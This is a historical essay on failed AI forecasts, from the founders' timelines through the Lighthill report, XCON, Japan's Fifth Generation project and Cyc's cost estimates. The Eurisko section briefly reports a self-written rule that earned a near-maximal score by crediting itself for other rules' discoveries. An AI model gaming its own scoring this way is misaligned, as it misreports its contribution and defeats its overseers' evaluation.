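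Minsky later said that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take four to 400 years. Muehlhauser could not confirm this. The earliest similar statement he found is from 1977, when McCarthy said AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take five to 500 years. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, McCarthy thought AI needed insight before routine effort could help, and his wide range reflected that. But he said this after the disappointments of the early 1970s, so it is poor evidence of what he or Minsky had expected before them.

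Other forecasters pushed their dates back. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive growth of science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his earlier date.

These forecasts do not show what most researchers thought. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention when human-level AI might arrive, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about its timing. In a 1972 survey of computer scientists, the largest group expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years.

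### Dreyfus's objection

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, examined AI research as a consultant to RAND, which published his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965. He argued that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each produced quick success on simple tasks and then little further progress. He compared researchers who treated the early success as the start of a steady advance to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon.

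Dreyfus thought progress had slowed because these programs did not work the way people think. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before working out any moves there, while a program has to search through sequences of moves. People solving a problem usually see which facts are essential, while a program tries the alternatives one by one or relies on its programmer to choose the facts beforehand. People also use context to interpret ambiguous words without first reducing the context to rules. He concluded that people do not do these things by following explicit rules, so researchers could not reproduce them by writing more rules.

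According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers hardly responded to the report, and often misrepresented it when they did. They did enjoy seeing an MIT chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967, since he had written dismissively about how badly such programs played. The game showed that chess programs had improved, but it was not evidence about whether people think by following rules.

Deep Blue is a better counterexample to Dreyfus's argument. It beat the best human chess player largely by searching through possible sequences of moves, so a program can outplay people without playing the way they do. The argument holds up better for tasks where nobody can list the permitted moves, such as conversation or ordinary vision. Hand-coded programs made slow progress on these tasks for decades, and learned systems eventually did them well. Those systems run on digital computers, which contradicts some of what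 Dreyfus wrote. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running the hand-coded programs of the day. With that correction, Muehlhauser finds the critique largely right, for roughly the right reasons.

He admits that he read it knowing how the next fifty years had gone. In 1965 he might have dismissed a philosopher whom the experts ignored, and a sensible funder might have done the same. But some of the same doubts came from inside the field. In 1961 Shannon, one of the four who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, pointed out that one machine can imitate another only if someone can describe the other exactly, and that nobody could describe the brain this way. He thought translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple job of its own, a description that fits neural networks. He was also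 right when he wrote two years later that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two.

Dreyfus and Shannon gave reasons to think that the existing methods would not produce human-level AI, and those reasons were available before most of the money had been spent. Neither of them estimated how much work human-level AI would take.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain the criticism came from the funder. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's head, Brian Flowers, asked for an independent opinion from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics. Lighthill had no background in AI and spent two months on the survey. The council published it with several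 replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. The bridge included any program that imitated a human ability, such as stacking blocks on an imaginary table, without doing a useful job. He found respectable work in automation and in the study of the nervous system, though much less than researchers had hoped. He thought the bridge had produced the least, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

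Lighthill's general explanation was the combinatorial explosion. As a knowledge base grows, the number of ways to combine its contents grows far faster, so a method that works on a small one fails on a large one. Programs did well only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He saw this dependence on human knowledge as a serious setback for the hope of general machine intelligence.

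Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill suggested comparing earlier predictions with their results before believing new ones. Flyvbjerg later recommended a similar approach for railways.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that Lighthill had overlooked the field's main purpose, to study problem solving for its own sake, whether a brain or a machine does it. He also rejected some of Lighthill's comparisons. Lighthill had praised a conventionally engineered automatic landing system, but McCarthy pointed out that it relied on radio signals and a runway guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

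McCarthy replied that researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had invented heuristics to deal with it. He was right, but this makes the founders' forecasts harder to excuse, since they set short deadlines despite knowing about the obstacle. McCarthy conceded that the inventors of general schemes such as GPS had published dated predictions and that "regrettably they were mistaken", and he wished that such people would express their hopes more cautiously.

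Lighthill also made some wrong predictions. He described handwriting recognition as "completely out of reach" and thought that a machine could learn to recognize spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Learned systems later recognized handwriting, and speech with larger vocabularies. His verdict on general hand-coded methods was much more accurate than his guesses about what other methods could never do.

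The report caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Large-scale funding did not return until the 1980s.

### Did military money reward optimism?

The main American funder in the 1960s was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). There is good evidence that it tolerated optimism about AI without requiring it. Saul Amarel's analysis of a puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river acknowledges ARPA's sponsorship (Amarel), although the puzzle had no obvious military use. J. C. R. Licklider, who took charge of ARPA's computing program in 1962, was himself uncertain when machines would think on their own. In 1960 he cited an Air Force estimate that they would do little military thinking alone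 before 1980. He allowed fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners before machines could do such thinking alone, but added that it might be "10 or 500".

The timing also suggests that the founders weren't making predictions just to get funding. Simon made his four predictions in 1957, the year before ARPA was founded, though RAND's Air Force contracts were already supporting Newell's work. McCarthy bet £250 of his own money that a chess program would do better than an experienced amateur by 1978. He lost, but the bet suggests he believed the forecast.

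But a funder can encourage optimism without asking for it. The people who chose to start AI laboratories were probably already optimistic about AI, so an agency that let them set their own goals would mostly fund optimists.

Pressure to exaggerate seems to have grown when money became scarce. The Mansfield Amendment required the Department of Defense to favor research with a direct military purpose, and the department's spending on AI fell in the early 1970s. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He gave no examples and did not say how much money the exaggeration brought in. His remark is still unusually direct evidence of incentive bias, because he was describing his own field and had nothing to gain by admitting it.

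## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1980–1993

The program DENDRAL needed a lot of hand-written chemistry to work out chemical structures, which Lighthill saw as a setback for AI. Edward Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford University had helped build DENDRAL, concluded instead that if knowledge of a narrow subject made a program useful, researchers should write down what specialists in other narrow subjects knew. Researchers called the resulting programs expert systems. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports that investment in them had reached around $1 billion a year by 1985. The most famous expert system, XCON, is documented well enough to show roughly what it took to write rules by hand.

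### How XCON configured a computer

Digital Equipment Corporation, a Massachusetts computer manufacturer, let customers choose the parts of their machines, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Before assembly, someone had to check that each order was complete and decide where to put its roughly 90 components. Digital had tried three times to automate this job with ordinary programming. In December 1978, John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the company that a program made of rules could do it. Digital would not pay until it saw evidence, so he built a prototype first. He called the program R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON.

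McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, gives one of the rules in English. It concerns a module that connects several terminals to the computer and has to go into a backplane, a board with slots. In simpler words, the rule is:

If

- the program is currently placing modules in backplanes,
- it has chosen the next module to place,
- that module is a terminal connector of this kind,
- the module has no panel space yet,
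- the program knows what type of slot the module needs, and how many,
- a backplane of the right type has enough free slots,
- the program knows the current load on that backplane, and
- it knows where the backplane sits in its box,

then start checking whether there is panel space for the module.

The program keeps a description of the order and of the machine as planned so far. On each cycle it compares every rule with this description, picks one that fits (usually the most specific) and carries out its "then" part.

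A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways forward at each, so the number of possible plans had 478 digits. XCON avoided this combinatorial explosion and hardly searched at all, because the parts could be placed in an order that never required undoing an earlier step, and its rules contained enough knowledge to find that order.

This worked partly because the task suited the method. McDermott's team nearly started with Digital's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many supported components as the new VAX-11/780 and looser rules for combining them. McDermott thought that Digital would probably never have adopted the program if they had.

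### What each rule cost

XCON's size changed as follows. The later counts come from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital engineer; *Expert Systems*, by Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986); and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype that handled simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Ready for testing on real VAX-11/780 orders |
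| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten, with redundant rules removed |
| December 1980 | about 850 | Could also plan floor layouts and follow special customer requirements |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Covered all VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | Also covered the PDP-11 family |
| 1987 | 6,200 | In use, but increasingly hard to change |

The last three dates are publication dates. The figure of 3,500 may already have been old when it was published, which would explain some of the jump in 1987.

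The prototype took about three person-months, at a rate of roughly four rules per working day. Bobrow and colleagues report that Digital then spent more than 50 person-years expanding it from about 700 rules to 3,500. That comes to about four working days per rule, more than fifteen times as long as for the prototype. This overstates the time needed to write a rule, because the 50 person-years covered all development, including correcting old rules and making the program run faster, but a company needs all of that work to get a working system.

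The increase had several causes. The prototype contained the basic knowledge, and the exceptions took longer. McDermott found that XCON needed twice as many rules for special situations as for the basic task, a milder version of what Bar-Hillel had called the 80% fallacy. Rules also affected one another, so an engineer who added one might have to redesign a whole group. After only nine months of additions, four people at Carnegie Mellon had to rewrite the program to make it easier to understand. The rewrite took about four person-months and left the program with a third fewer rules.

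Digital also kept changing its products. Soloway and colleagues found that about half the rules changed every year, and Wright (1993) cites Digital's own estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed annually. At 50%, a program with 700 rules needs 350 changes a year and one with 6,200 needs 3,100. Upkeep would therefore have grown almost ninefold even if each change had stayed as easy, and Soloway and colleagues say changes were getting harder. Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language, mainly to make maintenance easier.

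Finally, users wanted the program to do more. Of the roughly 2,500 rules that Bobrow and colleagues classify as additions, about half improved its knowledge of the original job. The rest covered new types of computer or new tasks, such as laying out cables. An estimate made in 1979 could not have included these additions, because nobody had asked for them yet.

In April 1979, McDermott judged from XCON's mistakes that it had roughly half of the rules it needed, and thought that four or five more months of work would be enough. It actually had only a third of the rules it would have by September. He still met the deadline, with a day and a half to spare, because adding rules was quick at that stage and the contract required only 75% of orders to be right.

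Six experts then checked XCON's plans for 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards, but from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Around a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings and another fifth came from data-entry errors, but the test had covered only a tiny fraction of possible orders. By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of VAX-11 orders.

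Engineers could measure and correct these errors because the subject was narrow. Digital had a list of parts, a steady supply of orders, and experts who could say whether a plan was right. When XCON made a mistake, an expert could usually explain what it should have done, and an engineer could turn the explanation into a rule. Engineers could also count the rules and the hours spent on them, and use those counts to plan the next year's work. A program meant to understand ordinary life has no parts list, and its developers cannot tell what share of the necessary knowledge they have covered. XCON's cost per rule is evidence of what each rule in such a program might cost, but not of how many rules the program would need.

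### The savings

By 1986 XCON was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million. Digital sold computers to AI laboratories and benefited from its reputation as a successful user of AI, so it had a reason to estimate generously. But even at $200,000 each, the 50 person-years would have cost $10 million, which savings of $25 million a year would have covered in about five months.

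Other companies seldom did as well. *Expert Systems* (Chang, Melamud and Seabrook, 1983) was a British consultancy's survey of the field for its corporate subscribers. It listed 41 systems, of which only XCON had made a real commercial difference. It put the cost of developing a typical system at perhaps $1 million or more, and predicted that expert systems would not revolutionize data processing within five years. The subscribers were deciding whether to buy the technology, so the consultancy had less to gain from enthusiasm than sellers did.

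By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and was saving an estimated $10 million a year, or $100,000 per system on average. That could be a good return on a small program, but it was far less than XCON saved, so companies that used XCON to judge what an expert system was worth were relying on the best case.

### Japan's ten-year plan

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a much more ambitious project at a conference in Tokyo. Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very-large-scale integrated circuits. The "Fifth Generation" would reason with knowledge. The planners hoped people could talk to the machines in ordinary language, show them pictures and consult them as experts. They also aimed for a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would do 90% of the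 work and leave the rest to people.

The ministry set up a research institute, ICOT, in April 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi. He recruited about forty young researchers, most of them on loan from Japanese electronics companies. The plan allotted three years to developing the basic tools, four to building subsystems and three to combining them in a prototype. The government spent about 54 billion yen, more than $400 million, on the project over the decade.

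Fuchi's group chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out how to use them. The rules about Maria in Lisbon could be a short logic program. To check whether she is in Portugal, the computer finds a rule that would prove it and then tries to prove each of that rule's conditions. ICOT wanted to divide this work among many processors running at once. Speed was measured in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one use of a rule. Existing machines performed tens of thousands per second, and ICOT aimed for 100 million to a billion.

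By 1992 ICOT had built several parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and had passed 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of its target. It had also written an operating system and experimental programs for law, genetics and chip design. To make logic programming work in parallel, the researchers had given up an attractive feature of Prolog, the established logic language, which automatically goes back and tries another rule when one fails. A program in ICOT's parallel language could not go back once it had committed to a rule, so programmers who needed a search had to write it themselves.

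The project did not produce machines that could converse or translate as the planners had hoped. Japanese manufacturers showed little interest in selling the project's computers, because ordinary ones had become much faster and cheaper and ran the software that customers already owned. The ministry offered ICOT's programs to anyone for free.

Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times in June 1992 that Fuchi defended the project by saying outsiders had exaggerated its aims and then blamed it for falling short. Fuchi had a point about the research program, which largely delivered the parallel machines it was set up to build. But the 1981 planning documents themselves had included translation and conversation. The planners had treated fast inference as the route to these abilities, though nobody had shown that speed was what was missing, and a faster computer applying the same flawed rules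 would only reach the same wrong conclusions sooner.

### Fear of Japan as an argument for money

The Tokyo announcement alarmed people abroad. Japanese companies had recently taken most of the world market for the newest memory chips, and many observers expected them to do the same with computers. Chang and colleagues listed the "widely publicised Japanese plan to overtake IBM" among the reasons for the sudden business interest in expert systems.

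In the United States, William Norris, head of the computer company Control Data, persuaded competing firms to pay for joint research. Their consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), began work in Austin, Texas, in 1983 under retired admiral Bobby Inman. MCC researched chip packaging, software and computer design as well as AI, and the Cyc project began there in 1984.

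The Defense Department's research agency, by then called DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. DARPA promised Congress a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Its director, Robert Cooper, also used the Japanese project to argue for the money.

Britain sent a delegation to Tokyo, and the government then asked a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to recommend a response to the Japanese project. The resulting Alvey Programme spent about £350 million over five years from 1983, of which the government paid £200 million. Russell and Norvig credit it with restoring the AI funding that Britain had cut after the Lighthill report. The government changed its mind mainly because Japan, a competitor, was spending money on AI.

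Feigenbaum was one of the most prominent people raising the alarm. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing to Japan and called for a national response. Feigenbaum had co-founded Teknowledge, a company that sold expert systems and tools for building them, so he stood to gain if readers believed him.

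In the same 1992 article, Pollack reported that some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to get more government research funding. This is a direct allegation of incentive bias, but it is weak evidence on its own. The scientists were anonymous and were talking about other people, and they spoke after the Japanese project had disappointed, when it was easy to call the threat exaggerated. Pollack did not identify a particular false statement or a grant that depended on one.

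People may have exaggerated the Japanese threat to win funding, since those describing it often worked in the field that would receive the money. But they could also have been sincere, because Japan had succeeded in memory chips and in 1983 nobody knew that ICOT's computers would find few buyers. As with Flyvbjerg's railway estimates, it is easier to show that the claims were too strong than to show that anyone knew they were. MCC is hard to explain as a trick to obtain public money, since its member companies paid for most of its work themselves.

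Rivalry can distort funding even if everyone is honest. An American official who saw Japan commit $400 million might reasonably have inferred that Japanese experts thought the project would succeed. A British official could then have cited both Japan and the United States as evidence. But the British and American programs were partly reactions to the Japanese one, so they were not independent judgements that the technology would work. A rival's budget shows how much its government is willing to spend, but it is almost no evidence of how hard the problem is. AI companies and politicians now make a similar argument about competition with China.

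### The 1984 panel on an "AI winter"

In August 1984, while AI funding was still plentiful, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether the boom would end badly. The association's magazine printed the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The chair, Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the McDermott who wrote XCON), asked the audience to imagine that within five years the Strategic Computing Initiative had collapsed, the Fifth Generation had gone nowhere, every startup had failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this an "AI Winter". He did not think it likely, but wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent it.

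Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book or two on the subject. When these groups disappointed their employers, he expected the companies' presidents to complain at the highest levels of the Defense Department. He also admitted to a failed forecast. Ten years earlier, when his colleague Eugene Charniak told him he was promising too much, Schank had answered that he could do it in ten years, but he now thought he might not manage it in fifty.

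B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticized the reasoning behind the high expectations. He said people saw a few working systems and concluded that intelligence needed only more of the same, such as 30,000 rules and faster machines to run them. He thought researchers had only weak theories of what knowledge is and how to use it, and that nobody had worked out what the existing methods could and could not do.

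John McDermott, XCON's author, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI. He thought they would learn what the technology could do and be pleased with programs that were merely helpful. When an audience member asked for examples of successful systems other than XCON, McDermott named several, but said he did not know how much the ones outside Digital were used or how much money they saved. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some failures and a shake-out among companies, but thought government funding would last and probably grow. DARPA had ended a large speech-understanding program in the mid-1970s, and he put the chance of that happening again at "nil".

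The pessimists were closer to the truth. The market for specialized AI computers collapsed in 1987, and that year Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, began cutting its spending on expert systems. The worst case did not fully happen, since XCON stayed in use, some companies survived, and the Fifth Generation project ran its full ten years.

Some experts on the panel warned against high expectations when they could have profited from them. Schank did so shortly after starting a software company, although he said that its products contained no AI. But the warnings also partly served the speakers' interests. Drew McDermott wanted to prevent a backlash that would cut off research money, and John McDermott described the panel's concern the same way. Schank wanted students and funding to go to basic research rather than commercial products. He said a DARPA official had told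 him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. A professor with a secure post could gain more from moderate claims that protected the field for twenty years than from bold ones that brought in another grant. A startup that needed investors within months did not have this reason for caution.

### What the boom had promised

Expert systems lost their appeal for several reasons. Senator emphasizes that they were costly to build and maintain, and that they were brittle, giving unreliable answers to problems at the edge of what their rules covered. Some also solved the wrong problem. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is only a small part of their work. Companies such as Teknowledge had hoped to sell "shells", general programs that would apply whatever rules customers added. But gathering the knowledge was the expensive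 part, and shells did little to help with it. Rule-based processing survived as a feature of databases and other business software, where few people called it AI.

Muehlhauser looked for predictions of human-level AI and concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow programs that companies could sell. The boom as a whole therefore shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction of human-level AI. Articles sometimes opened with grander ideas, as Fortune did in 1982 when it compared machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but that article went on to describe how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Two years later, Fortune reported that Minsky and Schank thought expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real progress toward intelligence would need new breakthroughs.

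## Cyc: forty years of writing common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought expert systems lacked the ordinary knowledge that everyone has and nobody bothers to state. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write it down. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) argued that AI researchers had understood for years how to represent and use such knowledge, but that "no one has sat down and done it". In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, Lenat and his coauthors were betting that mostly routine effort remained.

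### AM and Eurisko

Lenat came to this view through two earlier programs. AM, his 1976 doctoral project, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting mathematics. One rule was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly less restrictive version may be more interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by the reasons for doing it, and did the one with the highest score. It arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat watched it run and gave concepts their familiar names when he recognized them. Eventually AM fell back on trivial arithmetic and stopped, with a warning that no remaining task scored above 200. Lenat could get it going again by adding rules, but the new discoveries soon stopped too.

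His next program, Eurisko, could also write and revise its own rules. It helped him win Traveller tournaments in 1981 and 1982, in which players designed fleets of warships. Most opponents in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, while Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armored. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit, because every morning he removed the bad rules that Eurisko had written overnight. One such rule had earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

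Eurisko ran out of useful rules as well. Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from everything else they know, as when a doctor thinks of an infection as an invading army. He thought a program would need a similarly broad store of knowledge before it could learn much on its own, and he chose to write that knowledge by hand in formal logic. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the software designer Stephen Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agreed that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but treated how to encode it as a separate question.

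### How Cyc reasons

Cyc's knowledge base consists of assertions in a formal language. In slightly simplified notation, `(capitalCity France Paris)` records that Paris is the capital of France. Other assertions are general rules, like those in the program about Maria. Suppose someone wants a picture of a smiling adult, and one picture has the caption "Someone watching his daughter take her first step". Cyc can use these rules:

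- Only adults have children.
- Parents love their children.
- A child's first step is a big accomplishment.
- People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something big.
- People smile when they are happy.

The man has a daughter, so he is an adult and loves her. She has just accomplished something big, so he is happy and therefore probably smiling, although the caption mentions neither smiling nor adults.

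Lenat and colleagues wanted to use such knowledge to make expert systems less brittle. A medical program might have the rule that if a doctor asks "Do you have X?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has X. A programmer would normally discover the exceptions from the program's wrong diagnoses. In their example, an engineer tells Cyc only that a medical interview is a kind of questioning. Cyc already has general assertions about what questioning requires, such as that both people understand each other and that the person answering remembers correctly and wants to tell the truth. Cyc negates these conditions to produce six ways the medical rule can fail, none of which anyone had written for medicine.

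Most common-sense assertions have exceptions. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the example that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. You can see a heart during heart surgery, however, and you cannot see a nose in total darkness. Cyc therefore places each assertion in one or more contexts, or microtheories, and records what each context assumes. An everyday context assumes adequate light, while a fictional one may assume that vampires exist. Two contexts can contradict each other without harm, because Cyc has to account for their different assumptions before it moves an assertion from one to the other.

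Microtheories would help with Maria, since what happens in a film or a dream doesn't have to be true outside it. But someone has to choose a microtheory for each new assertion. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 of them, and researchers who studied the version for universities found that even a trained person could easily need several minutes to pick the right one.

### What Lenat expected it to cost

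The 1985 plan began with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, each of a different kind. The team would encode each article and the common sense that its author took for granted. For example, an article on coke, the fuel, does not explain why people make it from coal, because readers know that people run such processes when the product is worth more than the ingredients. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 people would add the other articles, about 30,000 of them, by copying the most similar entry and editing it. Most articles were one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues estimated that this stage would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day. The estimate excluded their own slower work on the first 400 articles and about half of the common sense.

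The estimate depended on how quickly the need for new common-sense concepts would decline. In late 1985 each article required dozens of them. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at one new concept for every ten articles. At that rate, 30,000 articles would need 3,000 new concepts, compared with 720,000 at two dozen per article. By 1990 the team had turned from what encyclopedias contain to what they leave out, so it never properly tested the guess.

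Later accounts attribute much larger estimates to Lenat. According to one, he said in 1986 that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. According to another, he and colleagues including Minsky, Newell, Feigenbaum and McCarthy estimated 1,000 to 3,000 person-years around the time of a 1983 meeting at Stanford. The 1985 paper contains neither person-year estimate, nor any estimate of the number of rules. The larger figures may cover work beyond data entry, but the choice of "original estimate" can still change any comparison by a factor of twenty.

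### What it took

The most detailed outside history is Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc*, which Liu calls an obituary. Liu puts the project's totals at about 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over forty years. These numbers come largely from statements by Lenat and his company, and nobody outside the company has audited them.

The actual total of 2,000 person-years is at the top of the range estimated in 1986. But the estimate assumed 250,000 rules, and Cyc ended up with 30 million assertions, 120 times as many. At 1,000 person-years, the estimate allowed about seven and a half hours per rule, while the actual total works out at about seven and a half minutes per assertion, so the two differences nearly cancel out. The assertions are probably also a different kind of unit from the rules in the estimate. Lenat later said that a rule took about 80 minutes to write, including debugging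 and testing. At that rate, 30 million rules would have taken more than 21,000 person-years, so most of the assertions must be much simpler statements, such as that surgeons are doctors.

The match is also weaker evidence than it seems because Cyc was never finished. Two thousand person-years over forty years is an average staff of fifty. The total reflects how many people Lenat could pay and for how long, and it would have been the same if the problem were ten times harder. The project took about thirteen times the 150 person-years estimated in 1985, although its plan had changed in the meantime. It is therefore too generous to say that Lenat guessed the amount of writing correctly.

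Counting assertions is difficult. Lenat reported in 1995 that the team had spent a person-century and written about a million of them. A public description of Cyc from about the same time counted roughly 400,000 "significant" ones, and *The binding roots of symbolic AI* (Yuret, 1996) called the project a "two person-century effort". Lenat considered the exact number a red herring, since a knowledge base may be larger only because it is written less concisely. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations, and the team could have written a million separate assertions such as that doctors are rarely plumbers and masons are rarely surgeons. Instead, it wrote one general rule that any two occupations are more or less unrelated unless one is a kind of the other.

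Some of the work also required new ideas. The team started with a simple language that described each concept by a list of properties, but it was awkward for statements such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", so they replaced it with a richer logic. They also stopped attaching a numerical certainty to each assertion, because dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules became unmanageable. Lenat later counted about 150 such technical obstacles and said the team had overcome them all by 1990. If he was right, the missing ideas delayed the project by only a few years, but the 1985 paper was wrong to assume that researchers already had them.

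Speed remained a problem because of the combinatorial explosion. The team wrote more than 1,000 specialized reasoning programs, each fast on one type of problem, and kept a general one for everything else. By 2007 they had noticed that Cyc worked faster with the general program switched off, and in 2010 they turned it off for good. An estimate based on the number of assertions would have left out the work on these programs.

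### The learning that did not start

Lenat always planned for people to write only a critical mass of Cyc's knowledge by hand, after which Cyc would learn by reading and eventually by running its own experiments. The 1985 and 1995 entries below come from his papers, and Liu collected the others from Lenat's books, talks and interviews.

| Year | Size of Cyc | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just begun | Cyc might read some of the remaining encyclopedia articles itself; no date |
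| 1990 | About 1 million assertions | Enough knowledge for Cyc to start learning by 1995 |
| 1991 | Not given | At about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995, Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from people |
| 1995 | About 1 million, in the new language | "Very high" hopes for learning and language understanding within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | As much knowledge as a typical person by 2007, at 100 million assertions; everything people know by 2011 |
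| 2015 | 15 million | 95% of the way to self-sustaining learning |

In 1995 Lenat recalled that the original plan had been to write a million assertions by hand and for learning to begin in the mid-1990s. Cyc had reached a million assertions, but he now expected the learning to happen in the following decade. His estimate of the number needed rose from one million to ten million and then to a hundred million. Each revision was reasonable, since nobody had built such a system before, but together they made the theory very hard to refute, because whenever Cyc failed to learn, Lenat could conclude that it needed more assertions.

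Lenat and colleagues had argued that the more a system knows, the more easily it can learn. If so, each new assertion should have become cheaper to add even before Cyc reached the threshold. Liu calculates that the cost stayed at about $5 per assertion from 1990 to 2010 and fell to about $0.70 after 2015. These numbers are rough, since even at $5 each, 30 million assertions would have cost only $150 million, well short of the $200 million total. The late drop might mean that Cyc's existing knowledge had begun to make new knowledge easier to add. Liu points out that it might equally mean that the company was now encoding business rules its customers had already written down, which is easier than working out what everyone knows.

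Cyc helped people enter facts about narrow subjects. In a database of terrorist groups that the company ran from 2004 to 2008, an analyst with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour by typing ordinary sentences. That was much faster than the project's average, but when a sentence was ambiguous, the analyst still had to choose among interpretations that Cyc proposed. Cyc never became able to read freely without supervision.

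### Who paid, and what Lenat told them

For its first ten years Cyc belonged to MCC, the research consortium that American companies had set up in response to Japan. Its members included Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, and according to Stanford Magazine they had plenty of cash for long-term projects. Lenat was therefore under little pressure to exaggerate, and the 1985 paper is unusually frank. It sets out milestones and describes what the team would do if it missed them. If the team could not encode the 400 sample articles after a few years of work, it would be "time to rethink the entire project".

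At the end of 1994 Cyc became a separate company, Cycorp, with Lenat as president. It had to support itself through contracts, and the first substantial government contract came in 1996. By 2005 about half of its revenue had come from US agencies. In 2003 it received $9.8 million from Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon program that searched data for signs of terrorism. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go. If so, a good part of the 2,000 person-years was spent on customers' problems and should not be counted as work on encoding common sense.

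Lenat made some of his boldest claims when he needed help or customers. The 2001 forecast accompanied the release of OpenCyc, a free portion of the system, when he hoped the public would add ten million assertions in a year. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he attributed a new commercial push partly to "the doneness of Cyc", though Cyc hadn't met the standard he set in the 1980s. He said most of what remained to add concerned particular industries.

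This pattern fits incentive bias, but Lenat had made an equally wrong forecast in 1990, when MCC was paying. He also kept working on Cyc until he died in 2023, long after most of the field had given up on the idea, so he probably believed what he said. Someone who doubted that hand-coding common sense would soon work is unlikely to have spent forty years doing it, so we would expect the leader of such a project to be confident whether or not it was close to success.

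### What outsiders could check

Lenat did not publish the code of AM or Eurisko. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that his description of AM was too vague and inconsistent for anyone to rebuild it, and that its success might have come from parts he had not described. Lenat conceded some of the inconsistencies and said that he should have provided the code, but did not release it. The code turned up in a Stanford archive after his death.

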